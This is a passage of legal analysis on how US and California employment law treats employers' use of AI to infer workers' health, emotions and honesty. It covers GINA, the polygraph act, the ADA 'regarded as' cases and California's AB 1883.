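An employer with evidence as good as Crete Carrier's might persuade a court that a health score was a business necessity. Two other federal laws mostly rule out that argument for the practices they cover. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 restricts how employers get information about workers' genes and their relatives' illnesses, even if they never ask the worker. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from using lie detectors. Neither law covers the clerk's weekly depression estimate, but each addresses a difficulty she has under the ADA.

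### A ban on acquiring genetic information

In passing the genetic information law, Congress noted that some states had sterilised people with genetic defects and others had required tests for sickle cell anaemia. It also worried that fear of discrimination would keep people from taking useful genetic tests. The law therefore forbids an employer to "request, require, or purchase" genetic information about a worker or a worker's relatives, with six exceptions.

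Genetic information includes a person's genetic test results, relatives' test results, and family medical history. A manager who learns that the clerk's mother has Huntington's disease, which is inherited, has obtained genetic information about the clerk without anyone testing her.

The statute does not define "request," so the EEOC did in its *Regulations Under the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008* (2010). Under *Acquisition of genetic information* (2012), in the Code of Federal Regulations, a request includes searching the internet for a person in a way likely to produce genetic information, or asking about someone's current health in a way likely to reveal it. It also includes actively listening to other people's conversations or searching someone's belongings to obtain genetic information.

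This definition would settle several of the clerk's arguments if it applied to her. Under the ADA, she has to rely on a footnote and a 1994 trial court decision to show that a secret search can be an inquiry. The genetic information rule covers such searches in a regulation, which the EEOC cannot withdraw as quickly as a guidance document. The word *purchase* also covers data from vendors, so an employer that buys a list of workers with a family history of cancer has broken the law, even if it never handled the underlying data.

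She could also use the definition to argue that an "inquiry" under the ADA can include a search that nobody notices. In ordinary English, "request" is narrower than "inquiry", so if a request can include such a search, an inquiry should too. The employer would answer that the EEOC needed a special definition to get that result and never wrote one for the ADA. Neither law mentions analysing data that the employer already holds.

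### Information learned by accident or in public

An employer does not break the genetic information law if it learns such information inadvertently. The regulation's examples include a supervisor who overhears a conversation, receives an unsolicited email about a colleague's sick father, or asks "How's your son feeling today?" and gets a full answer. A supervisor may also come across family medical history on a social media page that the worker has let the supervisor see. But the exception ends if the supervisor then asks probing questions, such as whether other relatives have the same illness.

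The rule is stricter when the employer asks for medical records for a lawful reason, such as to check a request for an accommodation. If the doctor's reply contains family medical history, the employer generally cannot call this an accident unless it had told the doctor to leave that history out. A similar rule for AI would help when a firm buys a productivity package that includes a mood score it doesn't want. The firm could call receiving the score an accident only if it had told the vendor to switch the score off.

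A second exception covers newspapers, books, websites and other sources open to the public. An employer may read in the local paper that a worker's brother died of an inherited heart disease. The exception does not apply if the employer went to the source to find genetic information, or if the source, such as an online discussion group about genetic testing, was likely to contain some. It also excludes medical databases, court records and most pages that require someone's permission to view.

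If an employer asked an AI assistant only about a job applicant's work history, and the assistant's summary of the applicant's public posts mentioned a parent's dementia, the public sources exception might apply. It would not apply if the employer had told the assistant to look for health risks in the family.

The employer must also protect the genetic information it learns. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) restricts disclosure "regardless of how the entity obtained" the information, unless it came from public sources. If Gary Messier's email to his managers in *Thrivent* had described his mother's migraines instead of his own, this rule would have protected the information even though nobody had asked for it.

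### The warehouse DNA test

*Lowe v. Atlas Logistics* shows how little an employer's purpose matters under this law. Atlas stored groceries for shops in a warehouse in the Atlanta area. In 2012 one or more people began defecating there, and the company had to destroy some of the food. Its loss prevention manager compared work schedules with the times and places of the incidents and listed suspects. Two of them, Jack Lowe and Dennis Reynolds, let a forensic scientist swab their cheeks. A laboratory compared their DNA with DNA from the faeces, and neither man matched.

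The laboratory measured the lengths of stretches of DNA between genes. These lengths differ greatly from person to person, so they can identify people, but they cannot show whether someone is prone to any disease. Atlas argued that the law covers only tests that can show this.

In *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics Grp. Retail Servs. (Atlanta), LLC* (2015), Judge Amy Totenberg of the federal trial court in northern Georgia disagreed. The statute defines a genetic test as an analysis of DNA or certain other substances "that detects genotypes, mutations, or chromosomal changes", and the laboratory's analysis did that. She also pointed to an exception that lets laboratories that identify human remains test their own staff's DNA to detect contaminated samples. Those tests have nothing to do with disease, so the exception would be pointless if the law covered only disease tests.

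The bill's history also weakened Atlas's case. The FBI had proposed a definition limited to disease-related tests, and eleven legislators had complained that the bill was too broad, but Congress kept the broad wording.

The EEOC had investigated the men's charges and said it could not conclude that Atlas had broken the law. After Totenberg's ruling, a jury awarded the men $2.23 million, as Law360 reports in *Lowe et al v. Atlas Logistics Group Retail Services (Atlanta), LLC*. Federal law caps most damages of this kind at $300,000 a person, even against the largest employers.

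Atlas neither sought nor learned anything about its workers' health. That would have been a strong defence under the ADA, because courts deciding whether a test is medical give most weight to what it is designed to reveal. But in the genetic information law, Congress defined the forbidden information by the kind of analysis that produces it, so the defence did not matter.

### What the polygraph law bans

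Congress took more than twenty years to pass the polygraph law. In *The Modern Lie Detector*, a student article in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, Hinkle (2021) counts almost fifty bills. In 1965 Representative Cornelius Gallagher called the tests "mental wiretapping" and said nothing could justify them, even if they worked. By 1988 about half the states restricted lie detectors at work, but employers could send people to a neighbouring state for the test.

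The law forbids private employers to "require, request, suggest, or cause" a worker or applicant to take a lie detector test. They also may not use, accept or ask about test results, or punish anyone who refuses a test. A worker can sue within three years and, unlike under the ADA, does not have to file a charge with an agency first. Labor Department rules require employers to display a notice explaining the law and bar them from pretending to use a polygraph, for instance by leaving one in the interview room to frighten people into confessing.

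Because the ban covers pretending to use a lie detector, it applies whether or not the device is accurate. A vendor could not defend its product by arguing that it performed no better than chance, as the seller of a poor depression tool might under the ADA.

The law does not apply to federal, state or local government employers. It also has a few exemptions that let private employers use the polygraph, but no other lie detector. Security firms and companies that handle controlled drugs may test some people. Any other private employer may ask a worker to take a polygraph while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, if the worker had access to the property and the employer reasonably suspects the worker was involved. The employer must first give the worker a written statement of the incident, the loss and the grounds for suspicion.

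Hinkle infers from these exemptions that Congress cared more about privacy than accuracy, because it allowed the tests in national security work, where mistakes would be most serious. The exemptions may simply reflect bargaining. One supporter, Senator Orrin Hatch, called them an equitable compromise between competing interests.

The written statement would help the clerk, who may otherwise never find out that the software exists. An employer that had to name an incident and explain why it suspected her could not score a whole office every week. The two laws can also lead to odd results. Atlas might lawfully have asked its two suspects to take polygraphs about the ruined groceries if it had had better grounds for suspicion than their shifts, but it could not ask them for a cheek swab.

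### Whether voice and face software is a lie detector

The EEOC does not count a polygraph as a medical examination, so workers must rely on a separate law, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which Congress passed two years before the ADA. Software that analyzes voices for stress might fall under either law, depending on whether the employer uses it to judge health or honesty.

The statute lists the polygraph, the deceptograph, the voice stress analyser, the psychological stress evaluator and "any other similar device" used to give a diagnostic opinion on someone's honesty. The Labor Department's rule also covers any system that analyses stress in the voice, even one that gives no opinion on whether the speaker is honest.

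Read literally, this could cover some call-centre software. Cogito's coaching product, for example, measures vocal strain. An agent's lawyer could argue that it uses voice stress analysis and that the employer therefore may not use it at all, regardless of what it reveals about her health.

The argument depends on whether the words about honesty apply to every device on the list or only to "similar" devices. Hinkle reads the department's rule as applying them only to similar devices. The law's separate definition of a polygraph gives her some support on voice analysers, because it includes the purpose of judging honesty, which would be unnecessary if the general list already required that purpose for every device. The employer has a strong reply that in 1988 a voice stress analyser was a product people bought to catch liars, and a court might well refuse to apply the name to a coaching tool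 that happens to measure strain.

Hinkle's main target is software that scores video interviews from applicants' voices, words and faces. She argues that it is a lie detector because vendors claim to find traits such as integrity in people's involuntary reactions, and because one vendor, Talview, said it could tell when candidates gave merely "socially accepted answers". Her evidence on Talview is good. She is less convincing when she reasons that these programs almost certainly assess honesty because employers value it, since the same reasoning would make almost any hiring test a lie detector.

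Her best authority is *Veazey v. Communications & Cable of Chicago*. Darryl Veazey's employer suspected him of leaving a threatening voicemail for a colleague and told him to read the message aloud into a tape recorder. He refused, fearing how the company might use the tape, and it fired him. The Seventh Circuit (1999) allowed him to sue. A tape recorder cannot detect lies by itself, but the judges held that it could count as part of a lie detector if the employer used the recording with a device such as a voice stress analyser. They thought Congress was unlikely to have meant the law to be so easy to evade.

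This reasoning would help the clerk if a court applied it to the ADA. Her keystroke log reveals nothing about her health until it is combined with a depression model, and without this reasoning an employer could avoid the rule by splitting a test into two steps. However, the judges excluded devices that show only indirectly whether someone is lying, such as a machine that compares a suspect's DNA with DNA from a crime scene.

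The law firm Venable (2024) has warned that employers could be liable under the federal law for using AI that detects lies. The recent suits, though, rely on a Massachusetts law, which is broader because it covers written examinations. The federal rules exclude written and oral honesty tests.

### Lawsuits in Massachusetts

An applicant named Baker sued the pharmacy chain CVS over an AI-analysed video interview. JD Supra's *Compliance Check* reports that a judge let him proceed on the claim that CVS had not given him the lie-detector notice Massachusetts requires on job applications. They then settled confidentially. Similar cases followed, many of them proposed class actions.

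*When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal Lie Detection?* (2025), by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes the case of Mozart Saint Cyr, who applied for a job at JPMorgan Chase. He alleged that the bank had him record a video interview on HireVue's platform, which analysed his words, tone and face, and could rate traits including integrity. (HireVue had announced in January 2021 that it would stop analysing facial expressions, though not voices.) Judge Brian Murphy dismissed the lie detector claim in October 2025 because Saint Cyr had shown only that the interviews could be used as lie detector tests, and had not plausibly alleged that the bank used them that way. The appeal judges also appeared doubtful of his claim at a hearing in July, according to *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law* (Cullen, 2026).

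Justin Korn sued Amazon, which had required him to take a "workstyle assessment". Amazon told applicants that it "uses mechanisms to detect suspicious test behavior and responses", including attempts to fabricate, HR Dive reported. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker's Lie Detector AI Claims* (2026) reports that Amazon also said such behaviour could affect current and future applications. In February 2026 Judge William Young ruled that Korn had plausibly described a lie detector test. Less than two weeks earlier, a judge had dismissed a claim against AT&T, which had merely told test-takers to answer honestly (Manganis, *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims*, 2026).

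Korn got further than Saint Cyr because he could quote Amazon's own description of what it was looking for. Under a purpose-based law, a worker suing over health inference would similarly have a much stronger case against a vendor that advertised depression detection than against one that sold the same model as a measure of engagement.

### Question, information or instrument

The ADA restricts questions and examinations, the genetic information law a category of information, and the polygraph law a type of instrument.

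| | ADA | Genetic information law | Polygraph law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a secret search or test count? | Disputed | A search can | Probably, if the employer causes the test or uses its results |
| Can the employer plead business necessity? | Yes | No | No, but it may use polygraphs in some investigations |
| Is there an exception for voluntary health programmes? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the law cover the clerk's depression estimate? | Disputed | No | No |

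The genetic information law is the more natural model for health inference because it does not depend on how the employer gets the information. But Congress chose not to extend it to the worker's own illnesses. Under the EEOC's regulation, information about a disease the worker already has is not genetic information, even if the disease has a genetic basis.

The reason for that choice is obvious. An employer can't observe a worker's genes and hardly any employer needs to know about them, so Congress could ban nearly every way of finding out. Health, however, is visible in daily life when people cough, limp, call in sick or ask for a better chair. Employers also need some health information to arrange accommodations and sick leave, and a bus company has to know whether its drivers can see. A ban on acquiring health information, written like the ban on genetic information, would make ordinary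 management unlawful.

The objection is weaker than it looks because family medical history is visible too, since workers often talk about their parents' illnesses. The law excuses managers who overhear such information but forbids them to seek it out. The same distinction would let a supervisor notice a limp but stop a firm from buying software to detect one. Employers' legitimate needs are harder to accommodate, because a health information law would need a defence for employers such as bus companies, and courts would again have to decide what counts as a business necessity.

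Such a law would also be harder to draft. Whether a laboratory analysed someone's DNA is clear, yet the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights (2018), which handles workplace complaints from staff of Congress, calls the courts "somewhat inconsistent" in applying the genetic definitions. Tiredness, stress and low mood are not so clearly defined. The drafters would also have to choose between the two standards in the EEOC's definition of a request. If the law covered only methods *likely* to produce health information, a vendor could argue that its tool was too inaccurate, and if it covered only methods used *for the purpose* of getting health information, a firm could argue that it never wanted the score. Covering both would close both gaps but leave employers somewhat less certain of what the law prohibited.

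A ban on specific devices is clearer at first, because an employer can check whether it owns a polygraph, but a list of devices soon goes out of date. The deceptograph, for example, is no longer sold. Employers also switch to methods the ban doesn't cover. Congress dropped a passage on written honesty tests from the final polygraph bill, and employers who had used polygraphs turned to those tests instead.

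The phrase "any other similar device" was meant to cover later inventions, and *Veazey* shows that it can. This wording works because a polygraph has essentially one use. A webcam, a call recorder or a general AI model has many, and the same model might both forecast sales and estimate depression. A legislature could not ban the model, so it would have to ban a particular use, and employers would then dispute what they had used the model for. Fisher Phillips already advises Massachusetts employers to document what their AI tools are for and to avoid vendors that promise "deception detection" or "honesty scoring".

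## Predictions of future illness: Shell v. BNSF and Sharona Hoffman's proposal

A legislature that stopped employers from using software to detect workers' illnesses would also have to decide how to treat predictions of future illness. The clerk's software estimates whether she is depressed now, but a vendor could train a similar model to estimate whether a healthy clerk will become depressed within a year. If an employer dismissed a healthy clerk over that forecast, she would probably have no disability discrimination claim under the ADA. Two federal appeals courts ruled in 2019, in cases that did not involve AI, that the ban on discrimination does not protect healthy people from an employer's fears about their future health.

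### A crane operator's weight

Ronald Shell had worked at a Chicago rail yard for 33 years, as a groundsman, driver and crane operator, when the railway BNSF took over its operations from a contractor and invited the staff to reapply. BNSF offered him a job if he passed a medical evaluation. He described his health as very good, but BNSF turned him down because his BMI was 47.5 and it did not hire anyone with a BMI of 40 or more to work around heavy equipment. It said it could reconsider him if he lost a tenth of his weight and kept it off for six months.

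BNSF reasoned that people as heavy as Shell have a much higher risk of sleep apnoea, diabetes and heart disease, any of which could make an operator lose consciousness without warning. Crete Carrier, the trucking company in *Parker*, sent its heavier drivers for a sleep study that could have cleared them, but BNSF rejected Shell on his weight alone.

To sue for discrimination, Shell needed a disability as the ADA defines it, which can be any one of three things: an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, a record of such an impairment, or "being regarded as having such an impairment". The "regarded as" part protects a healthy worker whose manager wrongly believes she has epilepsy. She has to show that the employer acted against her because of an "actual or perceived" impairment. The impairment need not be severe, but it cannot be both minor and likely to last six months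 or less.

Shell could not rely on his obesity because the Seventh Circuit had ruled a few months earlier that obesity is an impairment only if an underlying physiological disorder causes it, and he had no evidence of one. He argued instead that BNSF had treated him as if he already had the illnesses it feared he would develop. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in *Shell v. Burlington Northern Santa Fe* (2019). BNSF's chief medical officer had declared that he did not think Shell had any of these illnesses, and Shell had no evidence to the contrary. Judge Scudder wrote that "having" an impairment means having it now, and that one that does not yet exist "can be neither actual nor perceived".

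The appeals court's decision that Shell had no disability ended the case before BNSF had to defend its rule. The company had also pleaded business necessity, but the trial judge had refused to accept that defence without a trial because BNSF had not shown that obesity of this degree posed a great enough risk.

### A trip to Ghana

Kimberly Lowe, a massage therapist in Tampa, planned to visit her sister in Ghana in October 2014. Three other West African countries were having an Ebola epidemic, but Ghana had no confirmed cases. Three days before the trip, an owner of the business told her that he would fire her if she went, because she might catch Ebola and "infect everyone" at home. She went and lost her job.

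The EEOC sued on her behalf and lost in *EEOC v. STME, LLC* (2019), which the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, decided seven weeks before *Shell*. The agency relied on the Dictionary Act, a federal law under which words in the present tense include the future "unless the context indicates otherwise". The judges found that this reading turned the definition into "being regarded as will be having such an impairment". They also pointed out that the ADA explains "being regarded as having such an impairment" in a separate paragraph, where the words "actual or perceived" impairment contain no present-tense verb to extend to the future.

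Both courts cited the EEOC's own guidance in rejecting its position. The appendix to the agency's regulations excludes a "characteristic predisposition to illness or disease" from the definition of impairment. But an example in its compliance manual treated an applicant as regarded as disabled when an employer withdrew a job offer after learning that the applicant's genes raised the risk of colon cancer. The Seventh Circuit found the example hard to reconcile with the appendix and the statute. The genetic information law has protected such applicants since 2008, but it would not protect someone whose cancer risk an employer had estimated from shopping records.

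Judge Jordan, who agreed with the result in *STME*, wrote that the EEOC's position made "a lot of sense" as policy and that, on the facts alleged, the owner had engaged in the kind of stereotyping the ADA was meant to prevent. But he thought the text was too clear to allow the EEOC's reading.

The Eighth Circuit had ruled the same way in 2016 on the same BNSF weight policy. Two trial judges in Illinois had sided with the EEOC, one of them in Shell's own case, but *Shell* now binds trial courts there. In a law journal note on predictive AI in professional sport, Atwood concludes that teams do not violate the ADA when they act on fears that a healthy athlete will be injured, although the ADA's principles would support prohibiting this.

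### A forecast in place of a diagnosis

The clerk has a stronger claim than Shell as long as her manager's screen shows that she is probably depressed. If the firm dismissed her because it believed this, it would have regarded her as having an impairment, even if the software was wrong. But the vendor could change the label to "at risk of depression within twelve months" without changing the model, and the firm could then say, as BNSF's medical officer did, that nobody thought she was ill. A court might reject that defense if the label was changed only to make it possible. The defense would be harder to reject if the vendor had actually trained the model on people who became depressed later.

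The ADA's limits on examinations may help her more than its ban on discrimination does. The statute restricts inquiries into whether an employee *is* disabled, which doesn't easily cover predictions. But the EEOC's definition of a medical examination covers health generally, so it seems to include a test for future depression as well as one for present depression. After *Nawara*, the court that ruled against Shell could even award a healthy worker lost pay for an unjustified examination.

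Shell could not have used this argument, because the limits on health inquiries are much looser between the job offer and the first day of work. BNSF needed a job-related reason only if it rejected him because of a disability, and the court decided that a forecast of illness is not a disability. People who have an offer but have not started work are therefore the most exposed to rejection based on a prediction.

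### Hoffman's two amendments

Sharona Hoffman (2017), a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, described this gap in *Big Data and the Americans with Disabilities Act* before either 2019 decision. She argued that employers want to avoid absences and insurance costs, and that some already turned away smokers and obese applicants for that reason. Employers could now buy much better information, she wrote. Data brokers sold lists of people with depression, dementia and AIDS. Walmart had reportedly hired a company called Castlight to identify workers who had back problems or were likely to become pregnant, supposedly to offer them health advice. Analysts had found that bicycle shop customers were generally healthy and that people with low credit scores were less so.

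Hoffman's *Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Data* (2018) also covers medical tests that find signs of future illness in healthy people, such as software that predicts heart disease from photographs of the retina or psychosis from a patient's speech. Hoffman pointed out that an employer could run such tests on everyone it had offered a job and withdraw offers from healthy people whose results predicted illness.

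Hoffman proposed extending the ADA's "regarded as" provision to anyone an employer regards "as likely to develop a physical or mental impairment in the future". She also proposed requiring employers to tell applicants and employees in writing if they intend to obtain health-related data by any means other than traditional medical examinations and inquiries.

The notice requirement is worded as if data mining were not an "inquiry" under the present law, which workers' lawyers would dispute. It would still help the clerk considerably, because she could then learn about the software. But Hoffman did not propose to stop employers from making forecasts. She presented her amendment as bringing the ADA into line with the genetic information law, which forbids employers both to acquire the information and to act on it, but she copied only the ban on acting. A firm that gave notice could keep scoring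 the clerk every week, as long as it never used the score against her.

### Whether it would protect nearly everyone

Anyone can fall ill, so the amendment could protect every worker. Hoffman anticipated the objection that disability law exists for a defined and vulnerable minority. She replied that the "regarded as" provision already covers anyone whom an employer wrongly believes to be impaired, and that the laws against race and sex discrimination also protect white people and men. She found that the age discrimination law, which covers workers forty and older, is the only federal employment discrimination law that explicitly limits whom it protects.

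That is a good answer on who may sue, but the burden on employers depends more on which decisions they would have to justify. In a 2017 essay on American football, *The Americans with Disabilities Act and Discrimination Based on Predictive Health Data*, Hoffman imagined a club that ends a player's contract because its data suggest that he will develop a bad back or shoulder. Clubs collect data on heart rate, sleep, body temperature and head impacts, mostly to prevent injuries. Under her amendment the player would have a claim. The club would reply that it was buying several seasons of his work and that his chance of being fit to play is most of what it pays for. Few employers depend so heavily on workers' physical condition, but those that do would raise this objection with any legislator drafting the amendment.

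The burden on most employers would be lighter. The ADA's existing defences would presumably apply, so BNSF would not automatically have lost, but it would have had to prove a defence, which the trial judge said it had not yet done. Employers would also not have to accommodate illnesses that might never develop, because the ADA does not require accommodations for people who qualify only under the "regarded as" provision.

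The word "likely" is a more serious weakness. BNSF thought Shell had a substantially higher risk of certain illnesses than other people, but not necessarily that he would probably get them. Lowe's employer feared a catastrophe, however improbable. Both employers could argue that they never regarded anyone as *likely* to fall ill. Hoffman's football essay suggests a better test, under which a worker would only have to prove that the employer was worried about a future impairment that was not transitory. A statute covering people "at increased risk" would come closer to that test than her proposed wording does.

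The amendment would not cover every prediction employers might want. The Institute for the Future (2020), in a briefing book for a California state commission on work, warned that data collected on employees could predict pregnancy and that employment law might not adequately cover new kinds of surveillance. Pregnancy is not in itself an impairment under the ADA, so a worker fired because of such a prediction would have to rely on sex discrimination law.

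### Proving that a forecast exists

Shell and Lowe knew why they had lost their jobs because the employers told them. A worker marked down by software would usually hear only that someone else was a better fit. By Hoffman's account, the worker would have to show that the employer mined data or went to a data broker, learned something predictive about the worker's health, and based its decision on that. She concedes that this may be "extremely difficult if not impossible" for many people, and argues that the difficulty makes a flood of lawsuits unlikely. It would also let many employers who broke the law get away with it.

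Hoffman's notice requirement would help with the first step, because someone who knows that the firm buys health forecasts can ask for them in a lawsuit. However, an employer willing to reject people unlawfully may also skip the notice, and then nobody would know to complain. Hoffman hopes that most employers will obey the law voluntarily, which is plausible for large companies with compliance departments.

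The genetic information law gives some idea of what to expect. Areheart and Roberts (2019) treat it as a blueprint for protecting employees' privacy, but they also discuss how hard violations are to prove and count lack of awareness among the reasons for thinking the law ineffective.

### Acting before the decision

Other scholars would intervene earlier. Mason Marks's *Emergent Medical Data* (2021) focuses on the point at which software turns ordinary records into health information. In a shorter essay, Marks gives examples such as Facebook posts, YouTube viewing history and a credit card purchase. The 2021 article sets out three options: restricting the collection of such records, regulating the algorithms that mine them, and restricting what anyone may do with the results.

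The amendment Hoffman proposed in 2017 belongs to the last of these. Restricting collection would be awkward for the clerk's employer, which needs the claims she types, though it hardly needs a record of how long she holds down each key. Regulating the algorithm fits the clerk's case best, because the harm starts when the depression model runs on her typing. Marks also found little evidence that this kind of profiling works. That strengthens the argument for acting early, because a false forecast can affect a manager's opinion of her long before any decision she could challenge.

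Ifeoma Ajunwa, a legal scholar who studies workplace surveillance, has concentrated on wellness programmes. In *Health and Big Data*, she and her colleagues warn that large-scale data collection in these programmes could harm workers' privacy and expose them to discrimination, and they offer an ethical framework for vendors to adopt. Vendors deserve this attention because they may hold a forecast for each person even where the employer sees only group figures. A voluntary framework is a weak restraint on a company that could sell those forecasts, though a large employer could write the framework's terms into its contract with the vendor.

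In *What Genetic Testing Teaches About Predictive Health Analytics Regulation* (2019), Hoffman renewed her ADA proposal and also sought to control the supply of predictions by changing the federal health privacy rules made under HIPAA. Those rules mainly bind health care providers, insurers and their contractors. She would extend them to anyone who handles health information for gain, following a broader Texas statute, and would count predictions as health information. Brokers would then need a person's consent to sell a forecast to an employer, and would have to say on request who had received it. People could also sue over violations, which the federal rules do not allow.

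She also wanted developers to test their models on real people under the intended conditions of use, at several sites if possible. No federal regulator would require this of an employer's software, because the Food and Drug Administration oversees only algorithms for medical care. These changes would hamper a firm that buys forecasts more than one that makes its own.

### What legislators have done

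Congress has not adopted Hoffman's amendment, but California already had a similar law when she proposed it. The state's Fair Employment and Housing Act protects people whose employer regards them as having a condition with "no present disabling effect" that may become a disability. CalChamber's guide for employers, *"Record Of," "Regarded As" and "Perceived As" Defined*, calls this a "perceived potential disability". The wording on mental conditions was already in Justia's copy of the 2010 code. California's legislature has also declared that the ADA provides only "a floor of protection", according to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023).

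A Californian clerk could use this clause if her employer dismissed her because it thought she had mild depression that might get worse. She would have more trouble if the software had found no symptoms and had only placed her in a high-risk group because of her age, sleep and credit record. The employer must regard her as already having some condition, and a statistical risk may not be one. Shell might have argued that his obesity was such a condition, but BNSF feared that it would lead to other illnesses, not that the obesity itself would become disabling. The clause also concerns how an employer regards and treats people, so a manager who only kept the clerk's forecast on file would probably not violate it.

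## California's 2026 law: from a ban on inferring disability to a ban on inferring emotion

In 2025, California legislators introduced a bill that would have barred employers from using monitoring tools to infer a worker's health, disability or emotional state. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 does not contain the word "disability" and only bars employers from using AI monitoring tools to infer emotions or to collect data from the nervous system.

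### The 2025 bill

Isaac Bryan, a Democrat from Los Angeles, wrote both bills in the state Assembly, and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1221* (2025), the first bill, AB 1221, would have barred employers from using surveillance tools to infer many things about a worker, including disability, emotional or psychological state, and "health or reproductive status, history, or plan". The clerk's weekly depression estimate would have violated several of these prohibitions. The bill would also have barred predicting pregnancy from badge records, which the ADA probably does not prohibit.

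AB 1221 would also have helped her find out about the software. Employers would have had to give workers 30 days' written notice of a new tool, explain what it was for and which employment decisions it would affect, and let them see and correct their data.

Business groups objected that banning any tool *capable* of these inferences was impractical. Bryan agreed to change the bill's wording from a tool that "obtains or infers" the listed facts to one "used to infer" them. The amended bill therefore depended on how the employer used the tool, whereas the ADA cases depend largely on a test's design. A firm could have kept a general AI model as long as it did not use the model to estimate anyone's health.

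The Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills will cost, held AB 1221 in 2025, and it went no further.

### How AB 1883 lost its ban on inferring disability

In February 2026, Bryan introduced AB 1883, a shorter bill without the notice requirement. The version that the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment considered in March would have barred employers from using workplace surveillance tools to infer a worker's "protected status" under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Those statuses include physical disability, mental disability, medical condition, genetic information and sex, which in California law includes pregnancy.

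This was close to the ADA's rule, with "infer" in place of "make inquiries", but stricter in that the employer could not plead business necessity. It was narrower than AB 1221, which had covered health in general, because a tool that detected a cold or a bad night's sleep would not have inferred a protected status.

The March version also banned any tool that incorporated emotion recognition, which it defined as AI that analyses biometric data and physical state, such as facial expression, tone of voice, heart rate and skin conductance. In April Bryan replaced this with a ban on using a surveillance tool to infer someone's emotional state. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the change as a shift from banning technologies to banning practices. The change also happened to help the clerk, whose employer could have argued that the pauses between her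 keystrokes were neither biometric data nor a physical state. The new wording covered inferences from any kind of data.

The April amendments added a clause allowing surveillance tools for safety, as long as their AI made none of the forbidden inferences. In May, Bryan relaxed the limits on facial recognition and exempted some federal aerospace and defence work. The version the Assembly passed by 52 votes to 12 still banned inferring protected status.

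In the Senate at the end of June, Bryan agreed to amendments that removed the ban on inferring disability. The only bans left were on inferring emotion and collecting neural data. According to the Senate privacy committee's analysis, the amendments "dramatically narrow" the bill. The committee attributed the cuts to concerns about the bill's breadth and gave no separate reason for dropping disability. In August, Bryan also removed workers' right to sue and the protection for independent contractors.

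| Version | May an employer infer disability? | Rule on emotion | May a worker sue under the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1221, April 2025 | No | No inferring of emotional or psychological state | Yes |
| AB 1883, March 2026 | No | No tool that incorporates emotion recognition | Yes |
| April and May | No | No inferring of emotional state | Yes |
| 2 July | Yes | No AI tool capable of inferring emotional state | Yes |
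| 13 August | Yes | Same as July | No |
| 21 August, then signed | Yes | No use of an AI tool to infer emotional state | No |

A "yes" in the disability column means only that the bill no longer prohibited the practice. The ADA and the Fair Employment and Housing Act were still in force, though it was uncertain how they applied to inference.

The committee papers can mislead readers about the legislature's intent. A Senate analysis of 24 August still quoted Bryan as saying the bill prohibited tools that infer health status, almost two months after he had agreed to remove that ban.

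### What each side argued

The unions objected to emotion and brain-wave tools as invasive and unreliable. They named Verint, which owns Cogito. Cogito's software had monitored call-centre agents for the insurers MetLife and Humana and reported to supervisors which agents received the most prompts. The unions argued such tools could misread cultural differences in expression and label some ways of speaking "aggressive". Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, wrote that how people feel on a given day is "literally what privacy is made of".

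These two complaints are in tension, since a tool that cannot read emotions does not expose them. But both wrong and right scores can harm a worker, and the final law covers both. Poor accuracy is therefore not a defence, though it might be under the ADA.

The Senate committee also cited Cornell University research that found people monitored by AI complained more, performed worse and were more likely to want to quit. These effects weakened if the employer presented the tool as a way to help people improve.

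Business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, said the bans would prohibit legitimate tools, such as in-vehicle software that detects unsafe driving, systems that recognise shouting or calls for help, studies of how warehouse workers walk, and tools that flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Cities and counties worried that words such as "identify" and "infer" were too vague. They feared the bans would restrict their use of cameras, identity badges and chat programs such as Slack, and their ability to investigate fraud and threats of violence.

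Most of these objections concerned emotion, gait, faces and union activity. On protected status specifically, the business groups complained that employees often volunteer such information, for example by stating their health status in a staff survey or by joining a mentoring scheme for neurodivergent workers that meets in rooms with cameras.

This drafting problem is real but small, because an employer that reads an answer on a form has not inferred it. For AB 1221, the privacy committee's staff had already suggested stating that the bill did not cover information workers gave freely. The legislators could have done the same here and kept the ban. A bus company would have had a better objection, since the ban would have stopped it from using AI to look for signs of sleep apnoea in its drivers, however strong its evidence.

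### What the signed law covers

The law adds sections 1580 to 1583 to California's Labor Code. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026). As signed, it bars employers from using "a workplace surveillance tool that uses artificial intelligence on employees" to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data.

The law defines a workplace surveillance tool as any system or device that collects, or helps to collect, data about employees "by means other than direct observation by a person". Because this definition excludes what a person observes directly, comparing such a tool to an observant supervisor doesn't justify its use. A manager in California may still notice that a clerk seems sad, but may not use software to infer it.

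An employer might use the word "collects" to argue that the law doesn't cover its software. Suppose one program logs the clerk's keystrokes and another, from a different vendor, analyses the stored log. The employer could say that the first program uses no AI and the second collects nothing. A court could answer this argument as the Seventh Circuit answered the one about the tape recorder in *Veazey*.

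The late-August change from "capable of" to "for" matters more in practice. Under the July wording, a firm that bought a productivity package with a mood score would have broken the law even if nobody ever looked at the score. Under the final wording, the firm can argue that it used the package for something else. That defence should fail if managers looked at the score, even if the firm bought the package for another reason.

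The law protects employees but not job applicants, so it does not stop an employer from using AI to judge a candidate's emotions in a video interview. The ADA's limits on health inquiries, by contrast, are strictest before a job offer.

### Depression, diabetes and pregnancy

The law does not define "emotional state", and the clerk's employer would say that depression is an illness, not an emotion. The bills' history gives that argument some support. AB 1221 listed health, disability and emotional state separately, which suggests that its drafters considered them different. The legislature then deleted a ban on inferring mental disability but kept the one on inferring emotion.

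The clerk has the better argument. A model trained on the PHQ-8 estimates answers to questions about low mood and hopelessness, so its weekly estimates are predictions about her emotional state. The law has no exemption for emotional inferences that are also medical.

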